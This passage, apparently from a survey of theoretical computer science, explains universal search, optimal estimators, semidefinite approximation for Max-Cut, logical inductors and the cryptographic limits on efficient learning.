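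### Trying every short program on samples

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms return exact answers. Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5.2 applies the same idea to probability estimates, for questions that an efficient process can generate together with their answers. Generating them together can be easy even when the questions are hard to answer. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes can ask whether the smaller prime ends in a 3, and knows the answer without factoring the product.

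The estimator has a budget of K steps for running a single program, and it works as follows:

1. Set a length limit l, equal to log₂(K + 2) rounded down.
2. Generate l⁴ sample questions with their answers.
3. Run every program of up to l bits for K steps on each sample, and calculate its average squared loss.
4. Run the program with the lowest average loss on the real question for K steps, and output the result.

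For K = 10^12 the length limit is 39 bits. There are about 1.1 × 10^12 programs of up to 39 bits, and 39⁴ is about 2.3 million samples. The third step therefore takes up to

1.1 × 10^12 × 2.3 × 10^6 × 10^12 ≈ 2.5 × 10^30 steps.

A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 80,000 years to select a program, which would then answer the real question in a microsecond.

The large number of samples ensures that the winner is good and not just lucky. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of a given program's average loss over 39⁴ samples differing from its expected loss by more than 1/39 (about 0.026) is at most about 10^(−1321). Even with a trillion programs, it is almost certain that no average is off by that much. The sample answers can also be noisy, as long as the noise averages to zero for each question, because such noise adds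 the same amount to every program's expected loss and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Kosoy and Appel prove that this estimator is optimal with the same error allowance as in their general theorem. The estimator needs no advice if the process that generates the samples needs none. It still performs as well, within that allowance, as estimators that have advice of logarithmic length, because a short advice string can be included in a short program and the estimator tries all short programs. The method is a form of agnostic learning whose hypotheses are programs. It satisfies even the strongest of the four claims about optimal reasoners, since it learns a nearly optimal program from data in polynomial time.

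The total cost is roughly 2K² × (log₂ K)⁴ steps, a little more than the square of the budget, so the estimator runs in polynomial time and counts as efficient by the usual definition. But as in the general theorem, a rival is included only when the budget is exponential in the rival's length. A budget of a trillion steps allows rivals of up to 39 bits, which is less than five characters of text, and each further bit roughly quadruples the total cost. At any budget a computer could handle, the estimator is therefore the best of a collection of tiny programs.

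### An optimal method that is practical

Another way to prove an algorithm optimal is to show that no other efficient algorithm does better. The best-known example concerns constraint satisfaction problems, in which each variable takes one of a fixed set of values, each constraint involves a few variables, and the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. One such problem is Max-Cut, where the goal is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

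Michel Goemans and David Williamson gave an approximate method for Max-Cut in the 1990s. It first gives each node an arrow of length 1 in space, in place of a group. An edge whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 for opposite arrows and 0 for identical ones. Finding the arrows with the highest total score is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The method then divides the arrows with a random plane through the origin, and the nodes on each side form a group.

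For a triangle, the best arrows are 120° apart. Each edge scores 0.75, for a total of 2.25, although no division can cut more than two of the three edges. The random plane separates any two of these arrows with probability 120/180, so it cuts two edges on average, the maximum. The ratio of an edge's probability of being cut to its score is lowest at an angle of about 133.6°, where the probability is 0.742, the score is 0.845, and the ratio is 0.878. On every graph, the method therefore cuts on average at least 0.878 times the highest possible number of edges.

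Every constraint satisfaction problem with a fixed, finite set of constraint types has a basic semidefinite program like the one above, and a general procedure turns its solution into values for the variables. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra proved that if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction of the optimum than this method, apart from an arbitrarily small error ε.

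Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture concerns puzzles in which each node of a graph gets one of R labels, and each edge has a rule that determines the label at one end from the label at the other. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find by trying each label at one node and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard as soon as a few rules have to fail. Under the conjecture, for any small ε and δ, and a suitable number of labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most a fraction δ can.

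OpenAI published a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026), a catalogue of the release, records that the proof converts any 3-SAT formula into such a puzzle in polynomial time, for every fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2. The Lean version covers the full statement and runs to 475 files, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). A separate paper in the release proves directly that no efficient algorithm can improve on the 0.878 guarantee for Max-Cut unless P = NP.

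Raghavendra's theorem now depends only on P ≠ NP. That was still unproven in early December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. The theorem concerns the fraction a method can guarantee on the worst instance, so other programs may well do better on particular graphs. It also rules out a better guarantee only for polynomial-time algorithms. The new 3-SAT algorithm shows that an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time.

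Unlike universal search, semidefinite programming is in everyday use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls it one of theoretical computer science's main tools. The Max-Cut method has no hidden astronomical constant, although the running time of Raghavendra's general procedure rises very steeply as ε shrinks. The semidefinite approach does not need to try other algorithms because the proof of optimality already covers them.

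### Replacing program length with experience

Levin's shares depend only on program length, so a long program takes a long time to find even if similar programs have solved many earlier problems. Ray Solomonoff suggested using experience to give such programs shorter codes. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) develops this idea for language models that reason step by step. Its Theorem 3.2 replaces the share 2^(−l) with the probability m(A) that a model assigns to a program A. The search then takes at most A's run time multiplied by 1/m(A) and by a constant for the overhead of simulating A. Like Levin's search, it needs a way to check answers.

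Each bit that training removes from a program's code halves the bound on the time needed to find the program. Suppose that a 100-bit program has probability 2^(−100) before training and 2^(−20) afterwards. If the program takes one second to run, the bound falls from 4 × 10^22 years to 12 days.

Achille and Soatto measure how long a random search takes by dividing the number of steps on a successful path by the probability of that path. Someone searching for an n-bit password could guess the first k bits and try all combinations of the rest. A correct guess leaves 2^(n − k) steps but has probability 2^(−k), so the result is 2^n whatever k is.

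A search can achieve this cost by dividing its time among many partial attempts. Sampling one program at a time from m and running it to the end can take infinitely long on average, even if every program halts. Infinitely many programs run for 1/p steps, where p is the program's probability, and each of these adds 1 to the expected run time. For this reason, Achille and Soatto advise against sampling complete chains of reasoning from a language model one after another until one succeeds.

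Their theorems assume very little about how training works, so they establish little about what it achieves. They define the speed-up as the probability of the successful path after training divided by its probability before training. They call the logarithm of this ratio the information that the data carry about the solution, so their statement that "information is speed" holds by definition for any trained model. If training made the successful path less likely, the speed-up would be less than 1 and the information negative. None of their theorems shows that gradient descent makes that path more likely.

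To estimate how large the speed-up could be, Achille and Soatto replace the trained model with an ideal one, Solomonoff induction's simplicity-weighted mixture of all programs. For this ideal learner, the speed-up is at most about 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the process that generates the data. If that process has a 50-bit description, no amount of data can speed up the search by a factor of much more than 2^50, because even an untrained universal search could find the description with about that much extra computation. Training can therefore give a large speed-up only if the data come from a complex process.

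Their scaling law adds an assumption about the data, a generalisation of a conjecture by Wolfgang Hilberg about natural language. It assumes that the information shared by n tokens of training text and the next T tokens grows like n^β + T^β − (n + T)^β, for some β between 0 and 1. When n is much larger than T, the logarithm of the speed-up for a solution of T tokens is then about

T^β − βT/n^(1 − β).

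With β = 0.5, roughly the value for natural language, and a solution of 10,000 tokens, a million training tokens give a speed-up of about 2^95, and 100 million give about 2^99.5, close to the limit of 2^100. Achille and Soatto concede that 100 million tokens is clearly too low an estimate for a model trained from scratch. The derivation assumes that the learner recognises every useful fact and memorises it the first time it appears, and that the test problems come from the same source as the training data. A real model has to see a fact several times, and the facts a hard problem requires may be very rare in its training data.

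## Logical inductors: computable beliefs that are good in the limit

Universal search finds answers to individual problems, and Kosoy and Appel's estimators give probabilities for questions drawn from a fixed distribution. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities day by day. The paper defines a standard, the logical induction criterion, and proves that the algorithm meets it.

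A new standard was needed because classical probability theory, as in the licence-plate example, allows only a probability of 0 or 1 for a question with a definite answer. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated the digit.

One of the paper's examples is a sequence of harder sentences about π. Sentence s_n is "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) comes from the fast-growing Ackermann function. A(3) is 61, but A(4) is far too large to write out. Each s_n is short, and a computer could in principle determine whether it is true, but from n = 4 onwards the calculation is too long to carry out.

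### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. On day n, the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) between $0 and $1 for each sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If P_n(φ) is 0.1, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 10 cents each that day.

A "deductive process" releases a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

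A trader is a program that produces a set of orders for each day n, in time polynomial in n. An order is a formula that determines how many shares of a sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The formula must be continuous, so a tiny change in price cannot cause a jump in the order.

Since many sentences are still undecided on any given day, a trader's holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value them in every "plausible world", which is any assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, under propositional logic, with those proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

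Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, which takes a finite number of days. Every later purchase is a sure gain of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the list contains "φ or ψ", but neither φ nor ψ has a proof. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents together cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

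### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has four steps:

1. *List the traders.* Pair every program with every polynomial time limit. On each day, run the program for the time allowed, and make no trade if it has not produced valid orders by then. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. *Cap their losses.* For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
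3. *Combine them.* Trader number k joins on day k, and its copy with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b). The weighted sum of all their orders is itself a trader, called the trading firm.
4. *Set the prices* so that the trading firm gains almost nothing.

The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It applies the theorem to a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping the price between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous because the firm's orders are, so the theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, none of which can make money in any world.

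Suppose there is one sentence and two traders. At price p, one trader orders 0.75 × (0.8 − p) shares and the other orders 0.25 × (0.2 − p). The orders cancel at p = 0.65, the weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm therefore gains less than $1 over all days. Its losses from all the capped copies total at most $2, because the weights multiplied by the budgets add up to 2. Any one copy's weighted gain minus $2 must then be less than $1, so a copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Because every copy's gains are limited, no trader exploits the market.

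The limit is high. For trader number 20 with a budget of $1, it is about $6.3 million. If the list orders programs by length, even a 20-bit program comes after about a million others, and its limit has more than 300,000 digits.

### Four guarantees, applied to π

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties of logical inductors, usually by showing that if a market lacked the property, some polynomial-time trader could exploit it.

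The price of every sentence converges to a limit (Theorem 4.1.1). If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high without ever holding more than one share. The limiting prices form a probability distribution over the worlds that fit the axioms (Theorem 4.1.2). Theorems get probability 1, refutable sentences get 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. The price of each s_n therefore converges to 0 or 1. However, getting provable sentences right in the limit is easy, because a program could price every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof and then change the price to 1.

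**Learning ahead of proof.** If a polynomial-time program lists theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 (Theorem 4.2.1), even if the proof of φ_n appears long after day n. Otherwise a trader could buy cheap shares in these theorems, wait for the proofs and buy again. A related theorem covers sets of sentences of which exactly one is true. For example, the prices on day n of "digit number A(n) is a 0" through "digit number A(n) is a 9" have a sum that tends to 1, although the digit is unknown.

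Theorem 4.2.1 does not apply to the sentences s_n themselves, because some are presumably true and others false. Theorem 4.4.2 covers such a sequence φ_n if it is pseudorandom with some frequency p. This means that the fraction of true sentences tends to p in every infinite subsequence picked out by a rule that a trader could compute from the day and the prices. In that case, P_n(φ_n) tends to p. If the digits at positions A(n) are unpredictable in this sense and a tenth of them are 7s, the price of s_n on day n tends to 0.1, much as the optimal estimate for Kosoy and Appel's hard-core bit is 1/2.

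**Calibration.** Theorem 4.3.3 applies to any list of decidable sentences φ_n that a polynomial-time program can write out. It concerns the days on which P_n(φ_n) lies between a and b. Days near the edges of the range count only partly, and the total weight of all these days must be infinite. If the fraction of true sentences on these days converges, its limit lies between a and b. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range infinitely often.

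The second case matters in practice. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with all the sentences in a block sharing one unpredictable truth value. The right price for each sentence is 0.5. But after the fourth block, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true if that block was true, and at most 10% are true if it was false. A reasoner that priced every sentence at 0.5 would look badly calibrated either way.

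**Self-trust.** Let f(n) be some later day, and let E_n be the expected value of a quantity according to the prices on day n. Let I_n be 1 if the price of φ_n on day f(n) is clearly above a threshold p_n, 0 if it is at or below the threshold, and in between for prices only slightly above it. Let T_n be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. By Theorem 4.12.4,

E_n(T_n × I_n) ≥ p_n × E_n(I_n) − ε_n,

where ε_n tends to 0. Roughly, if the inductor assumes that its later probability for φ_n will be above p_n, its present probability is at least p_n too. For example, the price of s_n may be 0.1 today, but on the assumption that the price will be above 0.95 once the digit has been calculated, today's conditional probability is at least about 0.95.

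The theorem uses a gradual threshold to allow for exceptions such as the self-referential sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below 0.5". A later price of exactly 0.5 would make this sentence false, so a reasoner should not trust that price.

### Run time and rates of convergence

Of the four claims one might make about an optimal reasoner, this construction establishes existence and computability, but not feasible construction. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the run time as "abysmal". To test a single list of prices, the algorithm checks all 2^m assignments of true and false to the m sentences that the firm trades. It may have to test an enormous number of lists each day.

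Some of this slowness is unavoidable, because no polynomial-time program can be a logical inductor over axioms that can describe programs. If one could, a trader could run the same program to compute today's price for the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" before placing an order. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader buys. Otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells. Either way the trader gains at least 50 cents, and it can keep its risk bounded by waiting for each trade to settle before making another. The continuity rule does not prevent this, because the trader works out a fixed order in advance instead of reacting to the price. A logical inductor therefore needs more time than any of the traders it has to withstand, so it is not the best of the polynomial-time reasoners. Kosoy and Appel's estimators, by contrast, run in polynomial time,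 as their rivals do.

There is also no computable bound on how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a computable function f gave, for every provable sentence φ and every ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a day, later than f gives for some ε, on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If the sentence is provable, only the first search can succeed. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1 by another of the paper's theorems, so the second search succeeds. No algorithm can decide provability in arithmetic, so f cannot exist.

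The limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars on a trader's gains does not give a convergence rate either. A trader with a small budget has to wait for one sentence to be settled before it can safely bet on the next, and the wait can be arbitrarily long. Many prices may be wrong in the meantime without adding to the trader's profit.

### Changing the prices on finitely many days

The criterion does not restrict a market's prices over any finite period. By Theorem 4.6.1, if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is.

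Suppose a logical inductor is altered so that every price is 0 for the first trillion days, and some trader exploits the altered market. A second trader, built for the original market, can have the altered prices for those days written into its code. During that period, it ignores the real prices and places the same orders as the first trader. After that, both traders face the same prices and make the same trades, so their total gains differ by at most a fixed amount. Since the first trader has unlimited gains and limited losses, the second does too, and so it exploits the original market. But no trader can exploit a logical inductor, so no trader can exploit the altered market either.

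Any finite record of probabilities, however incoherent, is therefore the beginning of some logical inductor, because one can replace the algorithm's first prices with that record. So no finite set of observations could show whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. The original algorithm does guarantee a limit on each trader's gains from the first day, but a market with altered prices may not.

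*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, points out that the theory therefore gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimates of how much computation it needs for a given task.

Weakening the traders can make a logical inductor faster. The same construction works with traders limited to linear time, for example, but the resulting market learns fewer patterns. The AI Alignment Forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* states that an ordinary logical inductor's prices withstand even exponential-time traders if one looks at them only on certain days, spaced further and further apart. The longer gaps give polynomial-time traders enough time to do the exponential-time traders' calculations.

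Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest a practical version for a limited subject area. It would use a small collection of fast traders and find approximately stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent. They leave open the empirical question of whether this version would learn logical patterns well.

### Extending the idea to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions, or even decide which sentences to think about. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer apply a similar idea to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). They point out that theories of rational choice usually assume that the agent knows all logical facts, which leads to contradictions when the agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent. This happens in games, where the other players try to predict the agent's actions.

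In the theory of bounded rational inductive agents, a hypothesis consists of recommended actions and a promised reward. Roughly, such an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations achieve the high rewards promised.

Suppose that each day an agent can take either 5 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if s_n is true. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts that it will pay 10 cents on average. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, this prediction is correct and the ticket is better than the sure 5 cents. Another hypothesis also recommends the ticket but predicts an average of 50 cents, and repeated tests show that the ticket pays less. The agent should follow the first hypothesis without believing the second. It has to keep testing hypotheses, because one that failed early may do well later, but the tests can become so rare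 that their average cost shrinks to zero.

This standard also doesn't constrain short-run behaviour, since no finite series of choices can show that an agent fails to test something infinitely often. Oesterheld and colleagues also study games between such agents. They prove a "folk theorem", a type of result that describes which patterns of behaviour can be stable when players meet repeatedly. Their theorem describes the strategies to which the agents can converge.

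### The criterion as a description of good reasoning

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend their algorithm for practical use, but they defend the criterion as a partial account of good reasoning when there is not enough time to work everything out. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues compare the criterion with the classic "Dutch book" argument for the laws of probability. According to that argument, a reasoner whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows a mathematical fact that the reasoner has not worked out can also arrange a certain loss, so the argument, strictly applied, makes anyone who is not logically omniscient irrational. A reasoner fails the logical induction criterion only if an efficient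 program can produce a betting strategy that makes unlimited profits against it at limited risk.

"Logical Induction" supports its criterion mainly by showing how much follows from it. The paper lists properties that philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a reasoner with limited time, including coherence, calibration and self-trust, and derives ten of them from this single requirement. It acknowledges that people may disagree about how much a property is worth if it holds only in the limit.

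Some attractive properties are out of reach for any computable reasoner. For example, no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also have its confidence in every general law approach certainty as it checks more and more of the law's instances. An algorithm can at least meet the logical induction criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run. Its basic method of combining many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is still common in machine learning. The comparison supports using logical induction as a source of ideas and as an idealised model of a reasoner, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular reasoner built in some other way will come close to the ideal within a given time.

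The betting picture can still be useful over a finite period if one chooses the traders and the number of bets in advance. Each trader's earnings against a given set of probabilities are then a definite number, and arbitrage tests on language models measure quantities of this kind.

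## Small programs that no efficient learner can find

Universal search and logical induction are slow because they work through enormous numbers of programs. If standard cryptography is secure, no efficient alternative can always find the right program, even when that program is short and fast and there is plenty of data.

### A predictor with a 128-bit key

A pseudorandom function is a small program F that takes a key u and an input x and returns one bit. Anyone who has the key can compute F(u, x) quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from a table of coin flips, even if it can look up any entries it chooses.

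Suppose keys and inputs are each 128 bits long. Someone picks a key u at random and keeps it secret. A learner receives random inputs x with their labels F(u, x) and has to predict the label of a new input.

A circuit with the key built in gets every label right, so its squared loss is zero. The circuit is small because the key adds only 128 bits to a public program. An efficient learner without the key can get a loss of 0.25 by always answering 1/2, but it can't do noticeably better. If it has to answer yes or no, it will be right about half the time.

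The learner's 150 random examples are enough to determine the key. A wrong key agrees with the right one on about half of all inputs, so it fits all 150 examples with a probability of about 2^(−150). There are 2^128 keys, so the chance that any wrong key fits is about one in four million. But the learner has no feasible way to work out the key from the examples. Trying every key at 10^18 keys a second would take about 11 trillion years.

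The task thus has two optimal reasoners, one for each class of competitors. The best small circuit contains the key, while the best efficient procedure that starts from examples does hardly better than random guessing. The key is a form of advice, in the sense of Kosoy and Appel's theorem on optimal estimators. If the key is fixed for each input length, an advice string can contain it, and the optimal estimator with that advice is always right. This is impossible for a fixed advice string if a new key is drawn for every batch of examples.

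### Turning a learner into a code-breaker

The proof that no efficient learner succeeds is short. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the field, show how to turn any successful learner into a test that breaks the pseudorandom function. Suppose that a learner predicts new labels correctly 60% of the time, on average over keys. The test has access to an unknown function, which is either F with a random key or a table of coin flips, and works as follows:

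1. Draw a random input x′ and look up its label b.
2. Draw random training inputs, look up their labels and give these examples to the learner.
3. Ask the learner to predict the label of x′, and answer "keyed" if the prediction equals b.

If the function is F, the test outputs "keyed" 60% of the time. If it is a table of coin flips, the label of x′ is independent of everything the learner has seen, so the test outputs "keyed" 50% of the time. (The exception is when x′ is one of the training inputs, which has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−33) with a million examples.) This gap of 10 percentage points contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

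The argument still works if the learner chooses its own training inputs, because the test can look up those labels too. Nor does it matter what kind of hypothesis the learner uses, since the test needs only a prediction. It therefore covers neural networks. A large enough network can compute F with the key built in, so some setting of its weights has zero loss, but no feasible amount of training on examples will find that setting. (Gradient descent also fails on much simpler targets, such as parities.)

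Strictly, the definition is asymptotic. As the key length n grows, the advantage of every polynomial-time test must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n², or one over any other polynomial in n. This does not determine the advantage at any fixed length, so the claim about 128-bit keys is a further assumption about a particular function, such as a well-studied cipher.

Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in the 1980s how to build a pseudorandom function from such a generator. Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256. To label a 128-bit input x, the function applies the generator to its key, then keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of x is 0 and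 the right half if it is 1. It applies the generator to that half, uses the second bit of x to choose again, and continues through all 128 bits. The label is the first bit of the last half it keeps. Each label takes only 128 applications of the generator, although the function has 2^128 inputs.

### Five learning abilities

Pseudorandom functions also rule out more ambitious kinds of learning. Goldberg and colleagues rank five abilities from strongest to weakest, and call them "learning paradises" because all five are far beyond what any known algorithm can guarantee:

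1. *Extrapolation.* An unknown randomised program of at most s bits, with a time limit t, writes a long sequence of blocks. The learner sees the sequence up to a random point and has to generate the next block with nearly the right probabilities.
2. *Distribution learning.* The learner sees independent samples from an unknown efficient source, and has to write a program that generates new samples with nearly the same probabilities.
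3. *Agnostic learning.* An unknown efficient source produces inputs with labels. The learner has to find a hypothesis that is nearly as accurate as the best circuit of a given size.
4. *Learning with questions.* A small circuit determines the labels, and the learner may ask for the labels of inputs that it chooses. It has to find a hypothesis that is almost always right. The technical name is PAC learning with membership queries, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".
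5. *Weak prediction on average.* A known efficient process picks the circuit at random, as when someone draws a key, and another picks the inputs. The learner has to be right slightly more than half the time, averaged over circuits and inputs.

In each case the learner must run in time polynomial in the size limit, the time limit and the required precision. Each ability implies the one below it.

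An algorithm that extrapolates sequences can also learn distributions, because independent samples are a special case of a sequence. A program slightly longer than the source can run the source m times and write out the results. The next block has the same distribution whatever came before it, so an extrapolator with some past samples stored in its code generates new ones.

The step from distribution learning to agnostic learning is less direct. A distribution learner can treat each input and its label as a single string and write a program that generates such pairs. But this program generates its own inputs, whereas a predictor has to label the input it is given. The predictor can use the program by inverting it, which means finding random bits that make it output the given input, and then reading the label it outputs with that input. This inversion is possible because a distribution learner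 also breaks pseudorandom functions. From examples of such a function, it could write a generator of new, correctly labelled inputs, which is impossible for a truly random function. Without pseudorandom functions there are no one-way functions, so every efficient program can be inverted on typical outputs. (Strictly, the argument uses versions of these functions that have an extra public parameter.) A majority vote over many labels found this way is nearly as accurate as the best possible function of the input, however large that function is.

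An agnostic learner can also solve the problem of learning with questions, without asking any. If a small circuit determines the labels, the best small circuit is always right, so a hypothesis nearly as accurate as that circuit is almost always right.

The last step also uses cryptography, because a weak predictor is not allowed to query the function it predicts. If a learner that can make queries exists, it breaks pseudorandom functions by the test above, so one-way functions and pseudorandom generators cannot exist either. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton showed in 1993 how to build a predictor from the absence of these generators. They consider a program that draws a random circuit and prints m inputs followed by the circuit's labels for them. For large m, the program prints more bits than it drew at random, so it would be a pseudorandom generator if its output looked random. Since the learner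 rules out such generators, some efficient test can tell the real labels from coin flips.

If we replace 1,000 real labels with coin flips one at a time and the test's acceptance rate changes by 0.1 in total, it changes by 0.0001 per label on average. A learner can use this slight sensitivity to single labels to predict an unseen label correctly 50.005% of the time. This is barely better than guessing, but Blum and colleagues also proved that if some advantage over guessing is possible for every efficient choice of circuits and inputs, then high accuracy is possible too.

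If one-way functions exist, all five abilities are therefore impossible, because even the weakest could be used to break one-way functions. The argument of Blum and colleagues assumes only that one-way functions do not exist, so weak prediction on average is possible exactly when they do not exist, apart from a technical point about which input lengths count. It is not known whether their absence would also make all of the stronger abilities possible.

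### Predicting a source whose code is known

A forecaster who has the complete code of a source may still be unable to predict its output. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin studied a task called universal extrapolation, which *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) describes as a kind of reverse sampling. Given the output of an efficient randomised program, the task is to choose evenly among all the random bit strings that could have produced it. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that this is possible for every efficient program exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

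For the first direction, suppose we can continue the output of any efficient program. We can then invert a function f by using the program that draws a random x and prints f(x) followed by x. If the output begins with f(x), any valid continuation is an input that f maps to f(x).

Suppose instead that there are no one-way functions, and someone wants to continue a sequence, knowing the program that generates it. The program turns random bits into the opening of a sequence. Since this function is not one-way, one can efficiently find random bits that produce the observed opening, then run the program on them to get a continuation. The bits must be chosen with equal probability from all those that produce the opening, or the continuation would have the wrong probabilities. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had proved in 1989 that if every efficiently computable function can be inverted, then every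 such function can also be inverted with this kind of sampling.

If one-way functions exist, a program can draw a random seed and print the output of a pseudorandom generator one bit at a time. After enough bits, the output usually determines the seed and all later bits. Yet a forecaster that has the program's code but not the seed cannot efficiently predict the next bit with noticeably more than 50% accuracy. So even a full description of the problem may not make it feasible to construct the best predictor.

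Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, turned universal extrapolation into a general method of learning. They point out that the original paper had given only high-level ideas without formal statements. "Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions do not exist. Hirahara and Nanashima show that universal extrapolation would efficiently solve many learning tasks there, which makes Pessiland "a wonderland for machine learning", although it had seemed the worst of all possible worlds because it has neither fast algorithms nor cryptography.

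### Recognising that a short program exists

An efficient learner may be unable even to tell whether a short program explains the data. In the example, the 1,000 labels look like 1,000 coin flips, but given the inputs, the 128-bit key and the code of F are enough to describe them. An efficient algorithm that could tell that such a description exists would break the pseudorandom function.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved the much more general result that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is "mildly hard on average". The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. Mildly hard on average means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least a fraction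 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings. The result holds for every polynomial time limit of at least (1 + ε)n steps, for any constant ε > 0.

K^t is easy to estimate roughly for most strings, because few strings have a short description. There are fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of all 1,000-bit strings can be shortened by more than 10 bits. An algorithm that always answers "1,000" is therefore close to correct for almost all of these strings. An algorithm that does even slightly better can be used to break one-way functions.

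To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass use a function that takes a length ℓ and an ℓ-bit program, runs the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and the result. Inverting this function on a length ℓ and a string z means finding an ℓ-bit program that prints z. Anyone who could do this reliably could find K^t(z) by trying every length and taking the shortest that worked.

The proof of the converse uses a pseudorandom generator. Each of its outputs has a short description, consisting of the seed and the generator's code, while a random string almost never has one. An algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. But an algorithm that is right only for most strings might fail on all the outputs, since they are a small minority of all strings. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that loses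 very little of the randomness in its seed. Its outputs are spread so widely that an algorithm that fails on few strings must succeed on enough of the outputs to distinguish them from random strings.

Computing K^t for most strings is thus as hard as breaking one-way functions. A good estimate of K^t for every string would give the strongest of the five abilities. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) constructs an efficient extrapolator, assuming that an efficient algorithm can estimate K^t for every string x. The estimate must be at least K(x), the length of the shortest program for x with no time limit, and at most K^t(x) plus a term of order log n. Such an algorithm would exist if every NP problem were easy on typical inputs, but no such algorithm exists if one-way functions exist.

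The construction adapts Solomonoff induction to programs with a time limit. Extrapolating the history as if a random program had produced it can take time exponential in the history's "computational depth", which is roughly how much longer its shortest description gets if it must be quick to decode. For a source program of s bits, the depth can be of order s. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore cut the sequence into pieces. Candidate programs can read all the earlier pieces as input and have to output only the current piece. The depths of the pieces add up to little more than the depth of the whole sequence, so with enough pieces a typical one has a small depth and extrapolation is fast. The pieces cannot be too short, because each new piece adds some log loss, which is negligible only when it is spread over many symbols.

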